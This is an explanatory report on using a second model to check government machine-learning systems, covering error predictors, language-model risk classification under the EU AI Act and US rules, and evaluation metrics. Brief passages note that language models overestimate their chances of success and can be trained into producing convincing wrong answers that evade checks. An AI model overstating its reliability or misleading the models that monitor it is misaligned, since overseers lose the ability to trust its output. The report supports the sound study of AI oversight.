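# Using machine learning to assess the risk of other machine-learning systems in government

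## Why governments would check one model with another

Government agencies use machine-learning systems, programs that learn patterns from past data, to pick tax returns for audit, summarise medical records, answer callers and score applications for benefits. These systems all make mistakes, and an agency that relies on one needs to know how often it errs, whom the errors affect and how much harm they do. Staff have mostly checked by hand, reading documents, running tests and deciding a sample of cases again. A newer approach gives part of this work to a second model. The machine-learning system being assessed for risk is called the *monitored system*. A *meta-model* is a learned model that outputs a judgement about a monitored system or one of its decisions.

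A hypothetical benefits agency buys a model that scores 100,000 claims a year, and the score largely determines whether a claimant gets paid. The model is wrong on 5,000 of those claims, rejecting some people who qualify and approving some who do not. Nobody knows at the time which 5,000 are wrong, so the agency adds a meta-model that uses each claim and the vendor's score to estimate how likely that score is to be wrong. Claims with a high estimate go to a caseworker, who decides them afresh, and the vendor's score stands for the rest. A meta-model that estimates the probability that an individual decision is wrong is called an *error predictor*.

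Spotting a likely error is often easier than finding the right answer, so an agency may use a second model to check decisions rather than make them. This error predictor only has to send doubtful claims to a person. The agency may also have no right to alter a model that it bought. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) points out that because the predictor is separate from the system it checks, outside auditors can build it, including for data that the original system was not built on.

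### The limits of checking by hand

US federal agencies have to list their "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular need. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, of which agencies rated 445 as high-impact. The count is imprecise. Government Executive reports that it grew by 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports 69% and warns that the inventories are self-reported and never fully consistent. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their use cases.

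*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The benefits model would qualify. For each such use, an agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data quality and likely effects on the public. Someone not involved in development must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system for as long as it runs. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

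The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had trouble documenting its checks on AI. It listed 225 AI use cases as of December 2025. In a 2026 audit, its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined five high-impact ones already in use, all of which help select work for IRS staff. According to ExecutiveGov, two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had completed the other three under guidance older than the budget office's memorandum. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing. The IRS agreed with the findings and promised to finish the assessments by November 2026.

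These findings are about record-keeping. The inspector general did not conclude that the five models picked the wrong taxpayers, and IRS staff said that they had checked the data, each team in its own way. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, the auditors wrote that managers "did not prioritize" standard procedures, a problem that a meta-model cannot fix. Staffing was also a factor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the audit office of Congress, found that the IRS inventory grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, although some of the growth came from late record-keeping. Meanwhile, the research unit that compiles the inventory lost 63 employees who had worked full- or part-time on AI.

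The checks described so far are on whole systems, of which the IRS has a few hundred. Checking individual decisions takes far more work. If a caseworker at the benefits agency needs 20 minutes to decide a claim again, 100,000 claims take about 33,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 21 people. An agency that paid for this would have little reason to buy the model. It could instead review a random sample, which would give a fair estimate of the error rate but leave nearly all of the 5,000 mistakes uncorrected.

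Alan Shark, a public-administration scholar, argues for automated checking because of its scale and speed. In *AI auditing AI*, he adds that an AI auditor, unlike a human one, does not get tired or overlook details. The claim about details is too strong, since any realistic meta-model misses some faults. He is more careful about the drawbacks, noting that somebody has to audit the auditor, managers may trust the result too much, and two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots. In the benefits example, if caseworkers used to refuse self-employed claimants wrongly and both models learned from those old files, the meta-model would not flag the monitored system's refusal of the next one.

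The IRS already uses a two-level system. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes a tool that assesses the output of several machine-learning models and flags possible fraud, which a person then reviews. Its structure matches the benefits example, but it isn't a meta-model in the sense used here, because it looks for fraud rather than faults in the underlying models.

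### What a meta-model can read

A meta-model can use documents, the monitored system's inputs and outputs, later outcomes, or the system's internals, and the sources it uses limit what it can assess.

Documents include impact assessments, contracts and inventory entries. A meta-model could use a description of the benefits model to judge what sort of system it is and suggest a *risk tier*, the legal or administrative category that decides which safeguards it needs. It could not determine from the description whether the model decided any particular claim correctly. A description can also be incomplete. GAO found that over a quarter of the IRS entries lacked information on how the use would benefit the agency.

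A meta-model that has another model's inputs and outputs can assess individual cases. For example, it can learn that the benefits model tends to make errors on claimants with irregular earnings, and flag the next such claim. This works even when the vendor keeps the code secret. OMB's memorandum directs agencies without access to the code, model or data to use other methods, such as sending queries to the service and observing the outputs.

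However, to learn which past scores were wrong, the error predictor needs *ground truth*, the correct answer or real outcome for each decision. The benefits agency might get this from appeals or caseworkers' reviews, and the IRS can get it from completed tax examinations. Law360's *IRS Urged To Use Past Audits To Refine AI Tax Models* reports that the inspector general urged the agency to use past examination results to monitor its models. Outcomes arrive late and only for some cases. For example, if a claimant never appeals a wrongful refusal, the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal.

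Internals are the numbers inside the monitored system as it handles a case. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes methods that use a classifier's raw scores, intermediate features or gradients (measures of how its output would change if its settings did) to spot inputs unlike those it learned from. These methods can help an assessor judge whether a given claim is unlike the cases in the system's training data. An assessor outside the vendor can see these numbers only if its *access level*, meaning what it is allowed to see, includes them.

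What an auditor can inspect also depends on the type of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems, partly on this basis. An auditor can read the rules that programmers wrote for a hand-coded system, although thousands of interacting rules may be more than a person can follow. A system that learns from data may have no written rules to read.

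### Risk in a system and error in a decision

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, take a definition of this kind from the international standards body ISO and apply it to whole systems, including how people use them. One of their examples is software that scores students' writing slightly inaccurately. With the same error rate, the software poses little risk when it scores ungraded homework but can do serious harm in a national exam that decides who gets into university.

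An error predictor supplies only part of a risk assessment, because it estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong but not how severe the error would be. Suppose one claim has a 40% chance of a trivial underpayment, and another has a 10% chance of a wrongful refusal that would make a family lose its home. Ranking the claims by probability of error would send the underpayment to the caseworker first. The agency needs another source of information about severity.

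The likelihood of a risk depends on whether a team is assessing a single decision or the whole system. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has teams score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Any one claim at the benefits agency has a 5% chance of a wrong decision, which is at the bottom of the toolkit's "unlikely" band and scores 2. But the system is almost certain to wrongly refuse somebody this year, which scores 5. If the impact is 3 in both cases, the risk scores are 6 and 15. Both are correct, because the first is for a single claim and the second is for the system over a year. A system may also carry risks that no check of single decisions would reveal, such as an appeals process too hard for most claimants to use.

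### Measuring how well a meta-model works

Suppose that the agency tests its error predictor on a full year of claims and gets this result:

| | Score was wrong | Score was sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real faults that the meta-model flags, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound cases that it flags, here 9,500 of 95,000, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real faults, here 4,000 of 13,500, or about 30%, so about 70% of the claims that reach a caseworker are sound.

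People who see 80% and 10% tend to expect better than that. The explanation is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the fault is present, which here is 5%. Sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is more than four-fifths of a small one. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 7% at a base rate of 1% and rise to 67% at a base rate of 20%. Precision measured at one agency is therefore a poor guide to precision at another agency whose system errs more or less often.

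An error predictor can be useful even if only about 30% of the claims it flags are errors. The 13,500 flagged claims include 4,000 errors, while a random sample of the same size would include about 675. At 20 minutes per claim, reviewing the flagged claims would take fewer than three caseworkers, instead of the 21 needed to review every claim. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the meta-model classifies correctly, does not reflect this benefit. The error predictor's accuracy is 89.5%, while a useless model that never flagged anything would score 95%.

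The agency chooses the cut-off score above which a claim is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more errors but creates more false alarms. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fault gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing meta-models but a poor guide to workload. If the predictor in the table gave only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be 0.85, with ties counted as half, but its precision would still be 30%.

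AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the claims to which it gives a 30% chance of error should turn out wrong. Adding up well-calibrated probabilities over all its claims gives the agency a fair estimate of the total number of errors, about 5,000. Halving every probability would not change the order or the AUROC, but it would reduce the estimate to 2,500.

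All these figures come from a test on past data, and they hold only if new data are similar. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is now used on. Tan and colleagues note that the usual test, accuracy on data held back from training, assumes there is no such difference, and that this assumption often fails in real deployments. Suppose the eligibility rules change, the benefits model now errs on 10,000 claims, and the error predictor, trained under the old rules, catches only half of those errors. With false alarms still at 10%, it flags 14,000 claims, close to the old number, and precision rises to 36%. The tool seems slightly better to the caseworkers, but the number of missed errors has risen from 1,000 to 5,000. The agency will not notice unless somebody also checks claims that the predictor did not flag.

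### Where the idea comes from

The practice of checking one model with another has no single founding text. In this field, an assessor is a model that predicts how another model will do on individual tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls it an "external meta-model". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trace the concept to a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo and others. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) links assessors to an argument that, for risky uses, being able to predict where a system will fail should come before better average performance.

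Other researchers were already working on nearly the same problem under different names. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) lists four lines of research that had developed separately: spotting misclassified cases, spotting inputs unlike the training data, estimating a model's uncertainty, and letting a model decline to answer. Risk assessment of whole systems began earlier, in fields such as nuclear power and civil aviation.

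*From Misclassifications to Outliers* finds that current metrics still largely treat wrong answers on familiar inputs and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. The benefits agency receives both kinds of input on the same day, and a vendor could quote it an excellent figure for one problem that is almost no guide to performance on the other.

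## Sorting AI systems by risk from their written descriptions

Before an agency pays for checks on a system's decisions, someone has to work out the system's risk tier, because the tier determines which checks the law requires. The benefits agency needs this legal judgement for only one model, but a government with several thousand systems needs one for each, and has to repeat some of them whenever a system or the law changes. Because the evidence is mostly prose, researchers have tried giving the job to a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, which takes in and produces text. This kind of meta-model works only from written descriptions of the system.

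### From a register entry to a tier

The process starts with a description of the system, either an entry from a public register or a technical file from the vendor. Ideally it covers the system's purpose, its users, its input data and the people it affects. A search program then finds the relevant legal passages. It usually converts the description and each article of the law into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the articles whose numbers are closest to the description's. The language model receives the description and those articles, and returns a risk tier, its reasons and the articles that support them. Engineers call this combination of search and text generation retrieval-augmented generation.

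Doubtful cases go to a lawyer. An agency might count a case as doubtful if the entry lacks a fact the legal test requires, if the answer depends on an exception, or if the model assigns a different risk tier when rerun. The other cases get a quick look or none, which saves most of the labour but means that nobody catches mistakes in cases that did not seem doubtful.

Retrieval gives the lawyer a passage to check, but the legal texts it searches have to be current. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amended the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. It rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which is used to define part of the high-risk tier. It also moved the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, so a tool that still searched the 2024 text would cite a paragraph that no longer exists.

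An agency can add official guidance to the collection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include practical examples, which may be easier to match to a register entry than the law is. But the guidelines are not binding, and according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

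### The European criteria

The AI Act bans some practices outright, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires certain systems to disclose that they are AI, and imposes few requirements on the rest. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) turns these rules into a sequence of questions, which two legal experts checked. A language model that classifies a system from its written description has to answer much the same questions.

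Suppose the benefits agency is in Europe. Its model infers scores from past data, so it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. It does nothing that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring. Article 6 gives two ways for a system to count as high-risk. The first, which does not apply here, covers products, and safety components of products, that need a third-party safety assessment under EU product law. The second covers the uses in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as policing, employment, migration and access to essential services. Deciding who gets public benefits is on that list, so the model is high-risk unless an exception applies.

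The exceptions are in Article 6(3). A system with an Annex III use escapes the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the Act describes four situations of this kind:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
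- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. The benefits model scores claimants on their earnings and circumstances, so it would probably stay high-risk even if its vendor claimed an exception.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act lets the organisations that supply AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers) decide that their own system poses no significant risk. Under the European Union's amendment, a provider that claims an exception must still document its assessment and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

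Many summaries of the Act add a "limited-risk" tier for systems such as chatbots, which have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. A chatbot that also assessed benefit claims would be subject to both the disclosure duty and the high-risk duties, and a classifier that must choose exactly one label could not show that both apply.

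As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's bans and disclosure rules apply, but most duties that come with the high-risk label do not. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the formal start of enforcement for the bans and disclosure rules. Under the amended *Article 113*, new bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The requirements for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The classification rules in Article 6 follow the same timetable, so a European agency that sorts its systems now is mostly preparing for later duties.

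### The American test

In the United States, the duties for high-impact uses already apply. Under the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* describes how agencies apply this definition. Some kinds of use, including medical devices, biometric identification and critical infrastructure, are presumed to be high-impact. Officials may decide that a particular use does not meet the definition, but they have to keep track of those decisions. If the use is still considered high-impact, the agency's duties include training the system's users and giving affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. After the April 2026 deadline, agencies were supposed to stop using tools that did not comply.

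The two tests have a similar weak point. A European vendor can argue that its system only does preparatory work, and an American agency can argue that its system's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Both arguments depend on what staff do with the output, which a short description of the software may not cover.

### How often language models pick the right tier

The most direct measurement comes from Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They read the Act by hand, drew flowcharts of its rules, and used these to write four sets of instructions, one for each of the four commonly cited tiers. A language model then followed the instructions to write 339 short scenarios, each to fit a tier chosen in advance. Each scenario includes a role, a purpose, a type of system, its input data and a field of use.

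To show how the benchmark works, they built a simple classifier along the lines described above, with a search over the Act's articles and a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral. It got these results:

| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 86% | 89% |
| High-risk | 86 | 82% | 88% |
| Limited | 84 | 51% | 88% |
| Minimal | 99 | 97% | 29% |

The figures imply that the classifier was right on about 241 of the 339 scenarios, or 71%. Most of its errors were on the lower tiers. It recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and must have labelled nearly all the others "limited". Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act, which defines the top two tiers but not the lower ones. Their own definition of the limited tier may have contributed, because they based it partly on Article 10, which sets data-quality rules for high-risk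 systems.

An agency that only wants to find systems in the top two tiers can ignore that confusion. Its lawyers would read about 165 scenarios, roughly half the total, if they read only those labelled prohibited or high-risk. They would miss at most 18 of the 156 that belonged in those tiers, and fewer if some of the mislabelled prohibited scenarios were labelled high-risk. This would save a useful amount of work, but any prohibited system they missed would keep running without review.

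Precision would probably be lower on a real register. A quarter of the benchmark's scenarios are high-risk, whereas agencies rate only about 12% of the uses in the US federal inventories as high-impact. At that base rate, precision for the high-risk label would fall from 82% to about 65% if the classifier kept the same recall and the same false-positive rate, which works out at about 7%.

The generated scenarios are a bigger problem because they describe systems more frankly than vendors would. One of the prohibited examples is a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers to buy high-margin goods "without their conscious awareness". A vendor would more likely write "personalised in-store audio", which leaves out the words that link the system to the ban on subliminal techniques. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can match frank descriptions to the law. Even with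 a frank description, the right label is sometimes unclear. Davvetas and colleagues think one generated system, which manipulates social media to influence voters, could be either high-risk or prohibited.

The benchmark also does not measure how well the classifier explains its labels. The classifier's query asked for a detailed rationale, but its final instruction allowed only a one-word answer. A lawyer reviewing a doubtful case needs the reasons more than the label.

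### How people do at the same task

Judging the classifier fairly requires comparing it with the people who do this work now. Schnitzer and colleagues gave their questions, as a web tool, to 78 practitioners at a company with over 100,000 employees. They watched 11 classify a real AI project and left the other 67 to work alone. The study has no accuracy rate to compare with the 71%, but it identifies where people struggle.

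Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those named the question about product law, which requires knowing whether any of 20 EU laws demands a third-party assessment of the product. People in the observed group had trouble with the term "safety component" and even with "AI system". Several people also misread the questions about banned practices, answering about how the system might be misused instead of its intended use. People were more confident when their system had a clearly defined purpose, and often struggled when it was broad or unfinished. A language model given a vague entry has the same problem, but it may answer anyway.

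Only six of the 67 people clicked to get an expert's contact details, although the group rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature. So if an agency lets staff decide when to call a lawyer, few may do it, which is a reason to set the rule for doubtful cases in advance.

### What assistants get wrong about the Act

Newer models answer questions about the Act fairly well. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about it to eight assistants, five of them built for the purpose. For each question, an expert had listed up to five points that a correct answer needed to contain. When each question was asked on its own, 63% to 90% of answers contained every point, depending on the assistant. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5, with a basic search over the text, scored 89%, about level with the best specialist tools. It lagged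 behind them mainly on brevity and on citing the exact paragraph.

The two questions the assistants failed most often concern the Article 6(3) exceptions. One is whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The marking scheme required a clear "no", but the assistants tended to answer "not necessarily", and 45 of 48 gradings were fails. There is a good case for their answer, because a system that profiles people stays high-risk even if its task is narrow. Virgolin and colleagues include this rule in a sample conversation elsewhere in their test, and they concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. For triage, "not necessarily" is more useful because it prompts the agency to check whether the system profiles anyone.

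Other failures were more clear-cut. In a case about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, most answers left out duties the contractor would have as a user of the system. Almost every answer sounded professional, including the wrong ones, so a reviewer cannot pick out the doubtful cases by tone.

Virgolin and colleagues work for, or with, the consultancy that ran and funded the test. A language model graded the answers, and a person who reviewed 50 of its judgements agreed with all of them, although such graders have faults. The questions use the law as of 1 May 2026, and one is about Article 10(5), which the EU deleted in July.

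### A gap in the American inventories

Triage can also work on systems that already have a tier. The model assigns its own tier to each entry, and a reviewer looks at the entries where its tier differs from the agency's. This could have helped check the 2025 US inventories, in which the share of AI uses rated high-impact varied widely between agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 uses and rated two as high-impact, according to FedScoop. The share was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. At the government-wide rate of about 12%, HHS would have had around 55 high-impact uses.

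The gap warrants questions because HHS handles health care, child welfare and medical research, and the memorandum presumes that uses with significant effects on human health and safety are high-impact. HHS's inventory grew substantially from 2024 to 2025, yet none of the four uses it had put in the equivalent categories in 2024 was labeled high-impact in 2025. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that such a pattern should prompt immediate questions. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

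But a low share does not prove any entry is in the wrong tier. NASA rated one of its 425 uses as high-impact, which may be reasonable for an agency that makes few decisions about individual members of the public. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, where the presumption about medical devices is likely to apply often. Departments may also divide their work into entries differently. One that lists every internal chatbot separately will have a lower share than one that lists them together. The memorandum also allows officials to overturn the presumption if they have grounds.

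The individual entries are better evidence than the share. In 2024, the HHS office responsible for unaccompanied migrant children listed a tool to recommend which "notice of concern" forms staff should handle first. These forms report worries about the safety of children after they leave the office's care. A very similar entry in 2025 covers extracting data from the forms and checking that they are complete, with no mention of prioritizing them. HHS decided that this use was not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused" on extraction and its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions.

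A language model that compared the two years' descriptions could flag the missing function, but it could not determine why it was missing. If the office removed the ranking feature, the lower tier may be correct. If it removed only the sentence about ranking, software may still be ranking children's cases without the safeguards that the label requires. To find out, somebody would have to look at the tool or ask the staff who use it.

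Another HHS entry describes generative AI that would read essays from applicants for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not list it as even presumptively high-impact. Whether it should have depends on how reviewers use the scores. The scores may matter little if reviewers read every essay themselves, but if they never read the low-scoring ones, the software has in effect rejected those applicants.

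### The owner writes the description

In each of these cases, the deciding fact is missing from the text. The meta-model assesses a description written by the organisation that owns or supplies the system. Without outright lying, the benefits agency could describe the same model as "scores claims to determine payment" or as "organises claims to support caseworkers". The first description points to the high-risk tier, while the second resembles preparatory work and might qualify for an exception.

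The law relies partly on the owner's account of a system. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that providers are responsible for describing a clear "intended purpose", which determines the system's category. A language model that accepts the stated purpose therefore follows the legal test fairly closely, but it will not detect if staff use the system for something else.

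Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the way of measuring risk that puts its system in a lower tier, where the provider has fewer duties. For example, it could estimate the probability of harm from past incidents but collect very little data on incidents. The estimate would be zero, and the provider could truthfully write that it had observed no harm. They also argue that the Act mostly sorts systems by the severity of possible harm and considers probability second. This suits a model that reads descriptions, because a system's stated purpose gives some indication of how bad a failure could be. But descriptions rarely include the probability of failure, which the Article 6(3) exceptions can depend on.

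The best evidence on what owners leave out comes from *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 409 entries in the federal AI register that the Canadian government released in November 2025. Of these entries, 24.4% did not specify the system's data practices. Entries rarely covered how staff learn to interpret the outputs, and many that described error-prone tasks did not mention uncertainty. The paper lists register fields for the system's capabilities, developer and results, but none for how an official uses the output, which the American test and the European exceptions depend on.

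One entry covers a border agency tool that searches for names across data sets and flags high-risk travellers. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. According to Das and colleagues, the entry gives almost no information about how officers treat a flag, so a reader cannot tell whether it is a hint or automatically triggers a search. Another system identifies employment insurance cases in which "a recalculation will not result in any change". If staff close those cases without checking them, an error could cost somebody money they are owed. A language model should mark both entries as lacking information, but an unreliable one might put the second in the lowest tier because it sounds like clerical work.

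Some systems may be missing from the register, in which case a classifier cannot assign them a tier. Only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government appear in the register. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications and that critics have questioned for years, although they say it may be listed under another name.

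Das and colleagues studied the register and did not inspect the systems, so an omission in an entry does not show that the department lacks training or safeguards. They also had to interpret the entries to code them, and they did not calculate how often independent coders would agree. But the counts of missing fields and absent organisations do not depend on that coding, and they show that a risk tier based on the register alone would often rest on incomplete facts.

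### Reading the news for harm

News reports are one source of information about an AI system that its owner does not write. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that uses machine learning to find relevant news articles and group those about the same event. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm. An agency could match these reports to its register and reassess the risk tier of any system that appears in them, or of a similar system from the same vendor.

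Real AI incidents are very rare among the articles any such monitor would scan. Suppose a monitor scans 100,000 articles a day, of which 20 describe a real incident. With 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it would flag 18 real reports and about 100 irrelevant ones, a precision of about 15%. Someone would have to read the flagged articles before acting on them, or a second filter would have to remove most of the false alarms.

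Editors can measure the monitor's precision by reading a sample of the articles it flags, and estimate how many relevant articles it misses by reading a sample of the rest. Neither check covers harms that no journalist reported. A fatal self-driving car crash will make the news in several countries, but if the benefits model wrongly refuses a claimant and the claimant does not appeal, probably no article will mention it.

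## Predicting which decisions are wrong, and how many

A wrongful refusal that no journalist reports may still resemble refusals the agency already knows were wrong. Error predictors rely on this resemblance to pick out decisions for review and to estimate how many are wrong in total.

### Training an error predictor

The benefits agency could build its error predictor in five steps:

1. Caseworkers decide a random sample of past claims afresh, which supplies the ground truth. The vendor must not have used these claims to build the monitored system.
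2. The agency runs the monitored system on the sample and marks each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. The agency trains a second model on most of the sample to predict the mark.
4. It tests the second model on the rest of the sample.
5. It sets a threshold according to how many claims its reviewers have time to read.

A sample of 20,000 claims would keep about four caseworkers busy for a year and would contain about 1,000 errors to learn from.

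The condition on the vendor's data matters because models usually make fewer mistakes on the cases they were built from, sometimes almost none. A predictor trained on those cases would have few errors to learn from and would underestimate the probability of error on new claims. However, *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) describes a predictor called Risk Advisor that learns from a system's mistakes on its own training data. This approach suits a simple classifier better than one that fits its training data almost perfectly.

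The third step needs a loss function, a formula for how bad the model's predictions are, which training tries to make as small as possible. The usual choice for a yes-or-no mark is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [z × ln(p) + (1 − z) × ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of claims, z is the mark for a claim and p is the predicted probability that the decision is wrong. If p is 30%, the loss is 1.20 if the decision is wrong and 0.36 if it is right. If p is 1% and the decision is wrong, the loss is 4.61. If 30 out of 100 similar decisions are wrong, the average loss is lowest when p is 30%, so this loss rewards calibration as well as good ranking. A flexible model can still overfit its training sample, which the test in the fourth step should detect.

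The agency sets the threshold according to how many claims its staff can review. A caseworker who needs 20 minutes per claim can review roughly 4,700 a year. With one reviewer, the agency would set the threshold so that about 4.7% of past claims score above it. With three, it could flag about 14%.

When a system outputs an amount of money, the predictor has to estimate the size of the error. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested which loss to use for this on twenty problems with tabular data, some with numerical answers and some with categories. For the numerical problems, they often predicted squared error better by training on a loss that levels off for large errors, and converting the predictions back, than by training on squared error itself. They suggest that the largest errors are mostly noise, which a predictor can't learn. An agency should check this on its own data before adopting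 the method, since one of those large errors may be a household that is owed thousands.

### What the predictor receives

An error predictor can use the claim alone, or it can also use the monitored system's answer and *confidence*, the probability that the system assigns to its own answer. A predictor that uses only the claim can run before the monitored system does, so the agency can send a difficult claim straight to a caseworker. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to ignore the answer when the monitored system is a language model. Training can make such models better at producing convincing wrong answers, but these can't affect a predictor that never reads them.

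The drawback is that an input-only predictor leaves out useful evidence. Whether a decision is wrong depends on what the decision was, which the predictor has to infer from the input. It also leaves out the system's confidence, which is easy to obtain and can be used without a second model by flagging the least confident decisions.

A model's confidence can be too high or too low overall, and it can rank cases in the wrong order. The first fault is common in language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate, before trying each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to solve it, and every model overestimated its chances.

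An agency with labelled cases can correct for this. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) group cases into confidence bands ten percentage points wide, then replace each case's confidence with the actual accuracy of its band. If the benefits model is right on only 85% of the claims where its confidence is between 90% and 100%, the agency treats each of those claims as having a 15% chance of error.

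This correction can't fix a bad ranking within a group. Lahoti and colleagues point out that, more generally, rescaling confidence does not change the order of cases. They show a classifier of clothing images that was 94% confident in a wrong label, for a type of garment that hardly appeared in its training data, and less confident about another image that it labelled correctly. The classifier had few examples from which to learn that the garment was difficult to classify. For the benefits agency, the equivalent might be a claimant with an unusual combination of part-time jobs.

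Unlike a single confidence score, Risk Advisor splits the predicted risk by cause, and each cause has a different remedy. If similar claims have different right answers, the agency should send them to a person. If the training data contained few such claims, the vendor should collect more of them. If the monitored system is too simple for the pattern in the data, the vendor needs to build a different kind of model.

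Asking language models to rate more than their confidence may help predict their failures. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves on several dimensions and found that, for most models, another rating separated failures from successes better than confidence did. Adding ratings of effort to confidence improved prediction the most.

In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) compared an input-only predictor with the monitored system's confidence on image recognition. They used the loss above, but with 1 marking a right answer instead of a wrong one. They sorted the test images by the predicted chance of a right answer and measured the monitored system's accuracy on those at the top of the list. On one set of images, its accuracy was 64% overall. On the top 70% of that set, its accuracy was 90.9% when they sorted by confidence, 91.5% when they sorted by the predictor and 92.5%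 when they combined the two.

The last figure is impossible. If the system is right on 64.08 out of every 100 images, then even a perfect ranking puts at most 64.08 right answers in the top 70, which is 91.5%. The combined method exceeds the equivalent maximum in many other rows of the results, and the predictor alone almost exactly reaches it nearly everywhere, which would mean that it hardly ever ranked a wrong answer above a right one. Either the figures or Totakura and Chakraborty's description of how they calculated them must be wrong. The monitored systems were also deliberately weak, with accuracies of 64%, 23% and 20% on the three sets of images. *MetaErr* is a clear account of how to train an input-only predictor, but its results are not good evidence of how well one works.

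An agency can use its own data to find out whether a separate predictor identifies wrong decisions better than the vendor's confidence scores do. It can train one predictor on the claims and another on the claims plus the confidence scores, then compare both with the confidence scores alone on claims held back for testing. A predictor is worth paying for only if it outperforms the confidence scores.

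### Predicting the failures of language models

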